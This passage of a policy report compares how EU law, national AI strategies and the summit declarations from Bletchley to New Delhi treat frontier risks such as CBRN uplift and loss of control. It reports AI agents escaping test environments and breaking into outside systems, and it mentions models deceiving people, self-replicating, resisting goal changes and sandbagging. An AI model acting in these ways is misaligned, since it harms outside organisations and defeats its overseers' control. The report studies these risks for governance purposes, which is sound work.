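| India, 2025 | Human approval; controllability testing | Borderline tasked on loss of control |
| South Korea, in force 2026 | Public health, infrastructure, rights, finance | Duty on developers, but no frontier risk named |

South Korea doesn't fit the scale well. The four levels are ordered as if a government first names a danger, then studies it, and finally makes developers deal with it. The South Korean government went straight to binding duties without naming frontier risks, while Singapore's government named one such risk but imposed no binding duties.

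Singapore and South Korea would treat a developer differently if it suspected that its new model could help novices grow a dangerous virus. Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework includes an assessment of CBRN uplift before release, but the framework is voluntary, and a developer that uses it can ignore the result. In South Korea, a developer whose model is within the law's scope must carry out a risk assessment, but the assessment could cover only discrimination and service failures and leave out viruses. A regulator who objected would have to argue that "public health" covers the virus risk.

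There are good arguments for starting with either a voluntary framework or a binding law. Officials who have studied a danger are more likely to write a sensible rule about it, and a law that lists particular dangers may miss a new one. Singapore's approach also lets the government change its tests as models change. But voluntary frameworks matter most for the developers with the most to hide or to lose from delay, and those developers are the least likely to volunteer. Officials can also add detail to a binding law once it exists. South Korea could use further rules under the Act, like the one it is preparing for high-performance AI, to specify what a risk assessment must cover. Singapore would probably need a new law to make its framework mandatory.

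South Korea therefore seems closer to a working rule on frontier risk, despite saying less about it. Adding a sentence on weapons uplift or resistance to shutdown would be fairly easy. Finding people who can judge whether a developer's answer is convincing, the kind of expertise Singapore has been funding, would be harder. Acting on a bad answer from a company whose staff, computers and model are all in another country would be harder still.

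## European strategies and the role of EU law

EU law, like South Korean law, binds the developers of the most capable models, and EU texts also name loss of control and CBRN uplift as risks. A French or Danish official drafting a national strategy could therefore reasonably leave both risks to the EU. In that case, the strategy would omit them because the EU already addresses them, not because the government had overlooked the danger.

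### What the AI Act requires of developers

A model counts as carrying systemic risk under the Act if it meets a capability test, which includes a computation threshold. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles and recitals, shows that the European Commission can also designate a model, sometimes after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will meet the test, and officials can hear about it before it is finished.

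Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must then do four things:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack

Developers that release their models openly are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if the model carries systemic risk.

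Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act, as amended this year, still covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives European regulators a contact within their jurisdiction, which few other middle powers have.

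None of these articles mentions weapons or loss of control. The explicit language is in a recital and in the Code of Practice.

| Text | Wording on frontier risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | "systemic risks" | Binding |
| Recital 110 | Control and alignment, CBRN weapons, offensive cyber, self-replication | Guides interpretation, creates no duty |
| Code of Practice | Defines loss of control, CBRN and cyber risks | Voluntary |

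The Act reaches the level of duty on the four-level scale. The recital also gives European regulators a stronger position than South Korean regulators, whose law names no frontier risk.

### How the Code of Practice works

A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which creates some pressure to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's part on systemic risk. Signatories must always assess the risks of CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control in much the usual way and lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

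For each danger, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

For biological weapons, a company might set its first tier at helping a trained virologist with laboratory problems and its second at enabling a novice to grow a dangerous virus. If a new model reached the first tier, the company would need the safeguards it had promised for that tier. Its testers would have to test the version with the fewest safeguards and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must normally test the model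 too, and before releasing it, the company must write a report for the AI Office justifying its decision.

The main weakness is that each company defines its own risk tiers. The Code doesn't specify how much help a model may give a novice, so one developer could release a model that another would hold back. A company may also skip outside evaluators if an early search finds nobody qualified, or if its model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe.

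The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computation threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

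These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company's documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly and ask for its source code. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and CBRN incidents among the risks that developers must address, so the Commission clearly reads Article 55 in light of the recital.

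The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

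In the first hard case, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems last summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

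Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the models having escaped from a testing environment. The Act's scope clause covers companies that place models on the EU market, which suggests that a model still in the laboratory might not be covered. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. If the narrower reading prevails, the law will be weakest during internal testing, when the clearest known cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions have occurred. The Code would still apply to its signatories, who have promised not to continue developing a model whose risks are unacceptable.

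Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100. They cited Britain's institute as a model because it pays technical staff far more than usual and recruits in person in California, although it has no regulation to enforce.

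### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the need for changes partly to late technical standards and slow preparation by member states.

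The delay does not affect frontier developers. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the duties on general-purpose models. One change also strengthens the AI Office. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the office now generally has sole responsibility for supervising a product when the same company makes the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Schwab and colleagues cite Leicht's criticism that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act. That criticism is therefore fair for the rules on applications but much less so for the rules on models.

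### What national strategies add

The Act leaves national governments with a lot to do about frontier risk. The AI Office supervises developers, but it doesn't run hospitals, police forces or civil defence. If it learned that a model had helped someone grow a pathogen, each country would still need to know which agency should act. A national strategy could name that agency without duplicating EU law, as Australia's plan has begun to do for major AI incidents.

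Denmark's strategy of December 2024 is the most informative case because officials completed it after the Act entered into force. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a Clingendael Institute study for the Dutch foreign ministry, describes the strategy's four initiatives: a task force on AI in public services, a national centre for AI in society, a platform for Danish language models, and free access to Danish texts. The task force has since set a target of saving at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035. The strategy's main concern about foreign developers is that a few technology giants dominate the field and build American values into their models.

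The new Danish centre has published a report on narratives about AGI. This is some evidence of official interest in very advanced AI, but the report covers how people talk about AGI, not whether a model resists shutdown when tested. Denmark's technology diplomacy strategy, from May 2024, includes security cooperation through NATO. If Danish officials have written about AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks, they are more likely to have done so there than in a plan for better public services.

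The Netherlands published an action plan in 2019 to make its AI sector more competitive and a vision for generative AI in January 2024. Its current project is the AI Delta Plan. The name comes from the country's 1950s plan for dikes and dams to prevent flooding, but the minister responsible presents the AI plan as a way to strengthen the economy and reduce dependence on countries outside Europe. Crawford and colleagues report that the proposals include an agency for disruptive technology and a €200 million "AI factory" where companies can use a supercomputer. About €30 million would go to research on ethical, legal and social consequences.

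The Netherlands was also preparing an AI diplomacy strategy in April 2026, which may prove more relevant. Heijmans and colleagues told the ministry that Britain's institute focuses on emerging risks such as control and alignment, and they chose their four countries partly for leadership in fields such as AI safety. The Netherlands also co-hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023. Dutch diplomats therefore have the information and experience to include frontier risk, so lack of awareness would not convincingly explain leaving it out.

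France has had a national AI strategy since 2018. Heijmans and colleagues compare its approach to that of DARPA, the American defence research agency, because it funds many promising ideas instead of one large project. They also find that France has no central body for AI governance and divides the work among existing bodies. This makes it harder to tell from a strategy who, if anyone, is responsible for dangerous models. France's AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, told Crawford and colleagues that AI matters for industry, diplomacy and cultural influence, and emphasised multilingual AI and access for all.

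Germany's clearest recent initiative is an alliance with Canada, signed in February 2026, to reduce "strategic technology dependencies". Estonia's government hopes to double the value of the country's output within ten years and has worked with OpenAI to introduce chatbots in all schools. Estonian officials fear that their language could disappear from digital life because AI models work better in English. To help prevent this, Estonia is giving Meta four billion pieces of Estonian data for training its models.

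The newest official statements from Austria and Greece have similar themes. Austria's state secretary for digital affairs speaks of "trustworthy and human-centered AI" and technological sovereignty, and Greece plans a global forum on AI ethics. Such general language would count as silence on frontier model risk in a national strategy, but not in a minister's email.

These accounts show what the governments emphasise, but they aren't a sound basis for grading the strategies. The Clingendael study looks for ideas that Dutch diplomats could borrow, and the Bloomberg survey is mainly about competition with the United States and China. Either could easily have missed a short section on loss of control like the one near the end of Britain's 2021 strategy.

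### Would these governments say more without the EU?

Norway and Switzerland seem like natural comparisons because neither belongs to the EU, but Norway adopts much of the EU's single-market law as a member of the European Economic Area. The Digital Omnibus is officially marked as relevant to that area, so a Norwegian official writing today could expect EU rules to apply at home eventually. Norway's 2020 strategy never mentions AGI and rarely uses the words "risk" or "safe", as word counts by Koundouri and colleagues showed.

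Switzerland is outside both the EU and the European Economic Area, which makes it a cleaner but imperfect comparison. When a developer tests a model to satisfy the EU's AI Office and then sells the same model in Switzerland, the Swiss get some of the benefit without having passed a law. If a Swiss strategy doesn't mention frontier model risk, that could also reflect reliance on EU regulation.

Publication dates are better evidence of whether governments left frontier risk to EU law. France published its first strategy in 2018, the Netherlands in 2019 and Norway in 2020, but the AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024. If those early strategies omit frontier risk, it cannot be because governments were relying on duties that did not yet exist. Similar omissions occur far from Europe. New Zealand's 2025 strategy does not address frontier risk and Canada's 2026 strategy does not address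 loss of control, although neither government could rely on the EU to regulate its developers or keep its country safe.

Delegation to the EU therefore cannot be the general reason why strategies omit frontier risk, but it may have had some influence on European strategies written since 2024. It explains the lack of national legal duties well. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a separate French or German testing requirement would mostly duplicate it and could conflict with single-market rules. Delegation is a weaker explanation for why strategies don't discuss frontier risk at all, since a strategy can mention a danger in one sentence and add that the AI Office is dealing with it.

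A government that had deliberately left frontier model risk to the EU would also have reason to make sure the EU could handle it, for instance by lending specialists to the AI Office. According to Heijmans and colleagues, the Danish strategy's short international section covers reaching consensus within the EU, a European alliance for language models, and access to EU testing facilities for Danish organisations. They mention no offer to help the AI Office supervise frontier developers.

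## African, Latin American and Arab strategies

Governments in Africa, Latin America and the Arab world have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, to which European governments can leave the oversight of frontier developers. Any public action on frontier risk therefore has to come from these governments or from others they persuade to act. Their strategies mostly treat AI risk as a matter of bias, lost jobs, surveillance, disinformation and dependence on foreign technology. Some researchers think those harms should come first. Others argue that the most capable models could hurt poorer countries more than rich ones, and that governments in poorer countries should prepare now.

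### The African Union's list of risks

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) is the nearest thing Africa has to a common position, though it can't bind member states. It sorts the main risks into four groups:

- environmental harm, including emissions, water used to cool data centres, and electronic waste
- bias and breaches of privacy
- wider social damage, such as job losses, gender inequality and a growing gap between those who have AI and those who don't
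- threats to African values, including disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge

Loss of control, CBRN uplift and large-scale cyberattack are not on this list. Cybercrime comes up under privacy, mainly as scams against children, women and girls. Another passage suggests that Africa is less vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has only begun to digitise its heritage and culture. Limited digitisation may prevent models from copying songs and folklore that are not online, but it does not protect people from an engineered virus.

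Other parts of the strategy come closer to frontier risk. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, report that the eleventh of the strategy's fifteen action areas concerns technical standards for safety and security. Under that heading, the African Union asks governments to develop rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems". The Union also proposes a yearly conference on AI safety and an expert group on what AI means for peace and security, and has since appointed the experts. An OECD database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), lists the strategy's implementation period as 2025 to 2030.

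These actions are borderline "tasked" on the four-level scale. A group that studies peace and security could well look at AI-enabled weapons, but none of the three dangers appears in the wording that Segun and colleagues quote. They call the strategy a big step forward but criticise it for offering little on technical safety measures.

An older African text is more direct about control. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of the African Union, called on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. The principle would cover a model that resists shutdown, although the commissioners were probably thinking of machines that make decisions about people.

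### What the 26.8% figure measures

The best-known statistic on African AI safety comes from the abstract of an August 2025 paper by Segun and colleagues. Only 26.8% of the states measured showed "any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability". The sentence in the abstract begins with an analysis of national strategies, so a reader could easily mistake the number for a share of strategies. Research ICT Africa's webinar report, *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, also presents it as a finding about strategies.

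The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries that covers nineteen subjects, found activity on "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability" in 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed (26.8%). It counted a country as active if there was at least one of three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions, or work by non-state actors such as universities and charities.

A university project could therefore put a country among the eleven even if its government had done nothing. The researchers collected evidence from November 2021 to November 2023, before the African Union adopted its strategy and Kenya published its own. South Africa's 2024 policy framework was also too late to be included.

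Most of the evidence that counted was modest. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of evidence. Its Digital Masterplan calls for assurance that AI systems work safely and in a controlled, well-understood way before anyone deploys them widely. Rwanda's AI policy recommends precautions so that AI doesn't harm citizens, and Morocco's human rights council wants developers to protect rights from the design stage. These aims are sensible, but none is specifically about weapons or loss of control. The share of African states working on frontier risk by late 2023 was probably well below 26.8%.

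In the other 30 countries, the researchers found no local work on AI safety or reliability, even in this broad sense. Africa's average score on the subject was the lowest of any region.

### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. The commitment most relevant to frontier risk is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Schwab and colleagues found in their legal mapping. With that channel, a Kenyan hospital that discovered a chatbot had given someone instructions for making a toxin would know whom to tell, but the government would still have to get an answer from a developer on another continent.

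Nigeria's government released its strategy as a draft in August 2024. The strategy's five pillars cover infrastructure, the AI industry, adoption, ethical development and governance. Schwab and colleagues recorded no provisions from it.

The bills still pending in both countries in July 2026 are more ambitious than the strategies and include some of the strictest duties on developers in the legal mapping. They would be difficult to enforce even if passed. The EU can make a foreign developer appoint a representative because the developer wants to sell in Europe, but Kenya's economy produces only about $130 billion a year, so a company facing expensive tests might leave. Its departure would protect Kenyans from some harms but also deprive them of the product, contrary to the strategy's purpose.

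South Africa's written AI policy has moved backwards. The framework its government published for comment in 2024 had a provisional section on safety and security. According to Segun and colleagues, it called for strong cybersecurity to protect AI systems and for ways to identify and reduce AI risks. The cybersecurity measures would protect AI systems from attackers, but not people whom attackers target using AI. The government then withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

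Many African governments have put off addressing frontier model risk. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) write that safety and security "remain background issues", far behind the use of AI for economic growth. They want the Africa AI Council, a new body backed by an alliance of 40 African countries, to set up a permanent task force, since few countries could afford their own specialists. They expect the council to avoid heavy regulation, and its declared purpose so far is to transform economies, industries and societies.

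### Brazil and Chile

Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028, whose title means "AI for the Good of All", has a budget of about R$23 billion. More than half the money is for innovation in companies, and a quarter is for infrastructure such as a supercomputer. Support for regulation and governance gets about R$100 million, less than 0.5% of the total. That leaves little for a laboratory that could test frontier models, though it doesn't prove that officials disregard the danger, because writing rules costs much less than building computers.

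Brazil's general AI bill is more relevant. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it was still pending in July 2026. It would ban some uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, and impose duties on high-risk systems. The Senate's version also covers general-purpose systems with "systemic risk", a term the EU also uses, but it defines that risk by the effect on fundamental rights. A model that helps someone spread a disease would threaten the right to life, so a regulator could probably include it. A model that copies itself to avoid shutdown would be harder to include until it had hurt someone, a weakness that South Korea's law shares.

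Brazil's existing, narrower binding rules show that its authorities are willing to regulate AI, but not that they have dealt with frontier risk.

Chile adopted its national AI policy in 2021 and updated it in 2024. The policy covers the conditions for developing AI, its use in the economy, and ethics and regulation. A 2024 government bill, now stalled, would sort AI systems by risk and ban the worst uses, much as the EU does for products. The bill mainly addresses how AI is applied. It would govern how a Chilean bank uses a credit-scoring system, but would have little effect on how an American company trains the underlying model.

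Latin America also lacks a continental strategy like the African Union's. Twenty countries signed the 2023 Santiago Declaration, which states shared principles, drawing on UNESCO's for AI ethics, but is not a plan. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, draws on a survey and interviews of experts and uses Latin America as its main case. It considers binding regional agreements unlikely soon because governments are short of money, divided and dependent on foreign technology companies. It recommends starting with a common vocabulary for risks and shared incident reporting, neither of which requires access to a developer's secrets.

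The experts consulted ranked military use as the most severe catastrophic risk. National AI strategies are usually civilian documents, so they are unlikely to cover that risk.

### "Out of control" in Arab strategies

*AI in the national*, an Arab Reform Initiative study of strategies that five Arab countries issued between 2018 and 2020, identifies six themes: national vision, economic growth, new jobs, regional leadership, the threat to employment and "AI getting out of Control". The last theme sounds like the evidence that other studies of national strategies failed to find. The study used thematic analysis, in which the researcher reads the texts repeatedly, marks key passages and groups them into themes.

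The phrase turns out to mean something quite different from loss of control.

| Country | What the study puts under "getting out of control" |
|---|---|
| Egypt | Bias, gender inequality, weak regulation, damage to language and culture |
| Jordan | Breaches of privacy and attacks on data centres |
| Saudi Arabia | Unspecified threats that call for regulation and ethical use |
| UAE | Rules that lag behind technology, dependence on software, cyberwarfare |
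| Qatar | Opaque systems, biased data, lack of accountability |

In these entries, society's dependence on software gets out of control, or change outpaces the law. None describes a system that people cannot correct or shut down. The Emirati warning that cyberwarfare capability will steadily increase comes closest to frontier risk, but the study ties it to industry's general reliance on software, not to what an AI model could do for an attacker.

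The study is also inconsistent about which strategies it covers. Its summary names Morocco as the fifth country, while its tables cover Jordan, and it lists Saudi Arabia's document as both included and excluded. All five strategies predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how Arab governments responded to it. The analysis is still useful as a warning about method, because a researcher who counted the theme's title as a mention of loss of control would credit five governments with a concern that the study does not report.

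The UAE's voluntary 2022 ethics guidelines reject AI that harms people autonomously and call for human override. These provisions are much closer to the usual meaning of loss of control than anything the study found in the UAE's 2018 strategy. The study covered only national strategies, so it could not have included the guidelines.

African texts can cause the same confusion. Segun and colleagues have a heading on "militarization, abuse and loss of control", but the paragraphs below it are about autonomous drones, terrorists who use open-source AI for propaganda, and armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons. In those cases the problem is that the wrong person controls the AI.

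### Should harms from deployment come first?

Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, thinks the international safety debate focuses on the wrong risks. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses a system and where. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, an automated welfare system with no right of appeal, and a medical translator that fails in a language nobody tested. A UN scientific panel has reported that machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

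A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause such harm, because the tests don't include the clinic, the language or the welfare office. Orembo adds that many safety measures depend on strong institutions. For example, a transparency report may change nothing unless a journalist can publicise it and a court can act on it.

This is a convincing case for testing AI in African languages and conditions, but a weaker one for giving frontier risk less attention, and Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate. Weak institutions also make frontier dangers worse. A country whose hospitals struggle with a mistranslated prescription would struggle far more with an engineered epidemic. The two priorities conflict mainly because money and expertise are scarce. If only three people in a ministry understand AI, working on biological weapons risks leaves them less time for welfare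 systems that may already be harming people.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, start from the same institutional weaknesses and reach a different conclusion. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They give six reasons for concern:

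- Automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour, on which many poorer countries have built their exports.
- Armed conflicts could become more frequent and more deadly.
- Repressive governments could watch and silence opponents at low cost.
- People who trust technology and have had little schooling could be easier to manipulate.
- Western values built into AI could push other cultures further aside.
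- A system with the wrong goals could cause mass death, or even human extinction.

Only two of the six reasons involve frontier model risk as defined here. The one about conflict includes biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and the last is about loss of control. The other four could be very serious, but a government could address them all without discussing dangerous models.

The argument about conflict is the best reason for these countries in particular to worry. Abungu and colleagues argue that rebel groups in poor countries could come to use advanced AI even if they lack the knowledge and computing power now, because foreign governments already supply drones to such groups, smugglers and civilian products offer other routes, and prices usually fall. This is plausible for weapons that someone can buy, but less clear for biological weapons, where the user still needs a laboratory.

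Their argument about mass death is different, because a system that escaped human control would threaten every country. They call it especially unjust if people in poorer countries died because of a technology that mainly benefits richer ones. That is a strong moral complaint, but it doesn't show what a government in Nairobi or Lima could do. They admit that domestic measures would have limited effect, because users can get round a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres that run the models are often abroad. So they urge governments to act while developers are still building these systems, by appointing expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, covering its risks in national policy, and forming coalitions to press companies and Western states.

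Some failures concern both sides of this dispute. Wiaterek and colleagues mention that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when researchers asked in Zulu. This is both the kind of language failure that worries Orembo and a failure to prevent dangerous misuse, and a test in English alone would have missed it. African researchers have also studied misuse directly. Research ICT Africa reports that Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI prompted an AI agent that had no safety guardrails to design toxic substances, and concluded that such models have significant potential for misuse. At the same event, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa argued that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", but agreed that nobody should neglect the problem.

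### How large a loss counts as severe

Frontier developers often define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the amount of money lost. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) point out that a financial loss a rich country could absorb might ruin a poor one, and they propose a different threshold for Africa.

| Threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
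|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) and OpenAI (2025) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Proposal for Africa | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of the country's GDP |

A loss of $200 billion would equal about 150% of Kenya's annual output but only 6% of Britain's. Kenya has about $10 billion in foreign reserves and might need decades of international help, while Britain could use its reserves and borrow the rest. Under the proposal, the threshold would be $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa.

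The comparison with California is less simple. Its $1 billion threshold is larger than São Tomé's entire economy, so it would miss a disaster there. For Kenya, though, $1 billion is less than 1% of GDP, which makes the Californian figure easier to reach than the African one. The two are equal when

0.05 × GDP = $1 billion,

which means a GDP of $20 billion. The proposal therefore lowers the bar for economies smaller than that and raises it for larger ones. Compared with the developers' thresholds, it lowers the bar for every country in Africa.

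Besides the size of the loss, the taxonomy of Ireri and colleagues requires that the harm would not have happened without frontier AI and that it comes suddenly. They trace how it could happen by looking at the hazard (the source of danger), the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and the exposure (the people and systems within its reach).

If criminals with little training used a frontier model to break into Kenya's mobile payment networks, the criminals and their model would be the hazard, unpatched software would be the vulnerability, and everyone who depends on mobile money would be exposed. Kenya's economy produces about $356 million a day. If the attack halved that, the loss would reach the $6.5 billion threshold after 36 or 37 days. A one-week outage would be a national emergency but would fall well short of the threshold. Even an outage long enough to reach it would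 count as a severe AI risk only if the criminals could not have caused it without the model.

That last condition is stricter than the one in California's law, under which a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. That law could therefore cover an attack that criminals might have carried out more slowly without the model. Ireri and colleagues chose the stricter test to concentrate scarce resources where AI is the main cause, but it may exclude many realistic cases, since attackers usually combine several tools.

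The requirement that harm be sudden excludes most of the harms that concern Orembo. If faulty medical advice killed 1,000 people over ten years, Ireri and colleagues would class it as a social impact, not a severe risk. Orembo calls such damage "slow violence" and considers it existential for the people affected. But a deployment failure would also be a severe risk if, for example, a faulty update gave many clinics the wrong treatment advice during an epidemic and hundreds died within weeks. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

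Ireri and colleagues found no distinctively African form of misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and similar designs, so a model that learns to exploit a badly chosen goal will do so wherever it is used. But use in Africa may expose faults that tests elsewhere miss, because the languages and circumstances differ from those in the training data.

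Many governments rely on human oversight, but a person can't stop an AI agent if the internet connection or the electricity fails, and fewer than half of Africans have an electricity supply that works most of the time. Ireri and colleagues therefore favour systems that remain safe when nobody can intervene, which is a harder requirement than the "human in the loop" in Canada's strategy or the human approval in India's guidelines.

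## What governments have signed, built and done outside their strategies

A government whose strategy omits frontier risk may still have signed an international text about it, set up an institute to study it, or reacted when a dangerous model appeared. Several governments have done all three. These actions are strong evidence that they knew about the danger, but much weaker evidence that they have a plan for it.

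### The Bletchley and Seoul texts

The first international text on frontier model risk is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the British government published. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to it that November. Besides the United States and China, there were 26 countries, including Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

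The signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They expected this to come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This language is stronger than anything in most of the strategies described so far. Their agenda included building "risk-based policies across our countries" and developing public sector expertise. The declaration allows for national differences in approach, so a government that did very little could claim to have respected it.

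The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, all of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration and a statement on cooperation in safety science, neither of which mentions catastrophe. The ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed the next day, is more detailed. China, Brazil and Ireland had been at Bletchley but are not among its signatories, which newly include Mexico and New Zealand.

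The ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. These risks correspond closely to CBRN uplift and loss of control, except that the first does not include radiological or nuclear weapons.

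The ministers' promises applied less evenly across countries. The ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks for the risks of frontier models within their own jurisdictions, including the risks of using such models. That applies to Kenya or Switzerland as much as to the United States. But the promise to promote outside evaluations covers only models "developed in our jurisdictions", so it requires almost nothing of a country without a frontier developer.

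The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Sixteen AI companies made a related promise at Seoul. According to a UK government press release, they would take advice from governments and safety institutes when deciding at what point they would consider a risk unmanageable. Two years later, however, Schwab's team found no capability threshold in any of the 127 prohibitions they examined in national texts.

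### Paris and New Delhi

The emphasis changed at the Paris summit of February 2025. Krishnamurthy reports in *AI Action Summit* that organisers sidelined discussion of AI risks, and that India, China, over 50 other countries and the European Commission signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement commends the first two summits for their work on safety but mentions neither catastrophic harm nor loss of control. Britain's refusal to sign does not show indifference to those dangers, since it had hosted the Bletchley summit and was running a testing institute.

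Judging by the wording of the summit texts, the shift from frontier risks to a wider agenda came between Seoul and Paris. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) places it at India's summit, a year after Paris, which it presents as widening the agenda to development. It groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that placed significant emphasis on frontier risks.

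The February 2026 summit in New Delhi went further in the same direction. Its declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade reproduced as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has sections on access to AI resources, growth, security, science, social empowerment, skills and energy. (It is a different text from the earlier New Delhi declaration of the Global Partnership on AI.) Its closest reference to frontier risk is a remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It never uses the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. The Bletchley Declaration, which isn't much longer, uses "risk" more than fifteen times.

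| Text | On catastrophic harm | On loss of control | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU; later New Zealand |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "severe risks", with chemical and biological weapons | Evading oversight, deception, self-replication | 27 countries and the EU |
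| Paris, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Over 50 countries; not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Nothing | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

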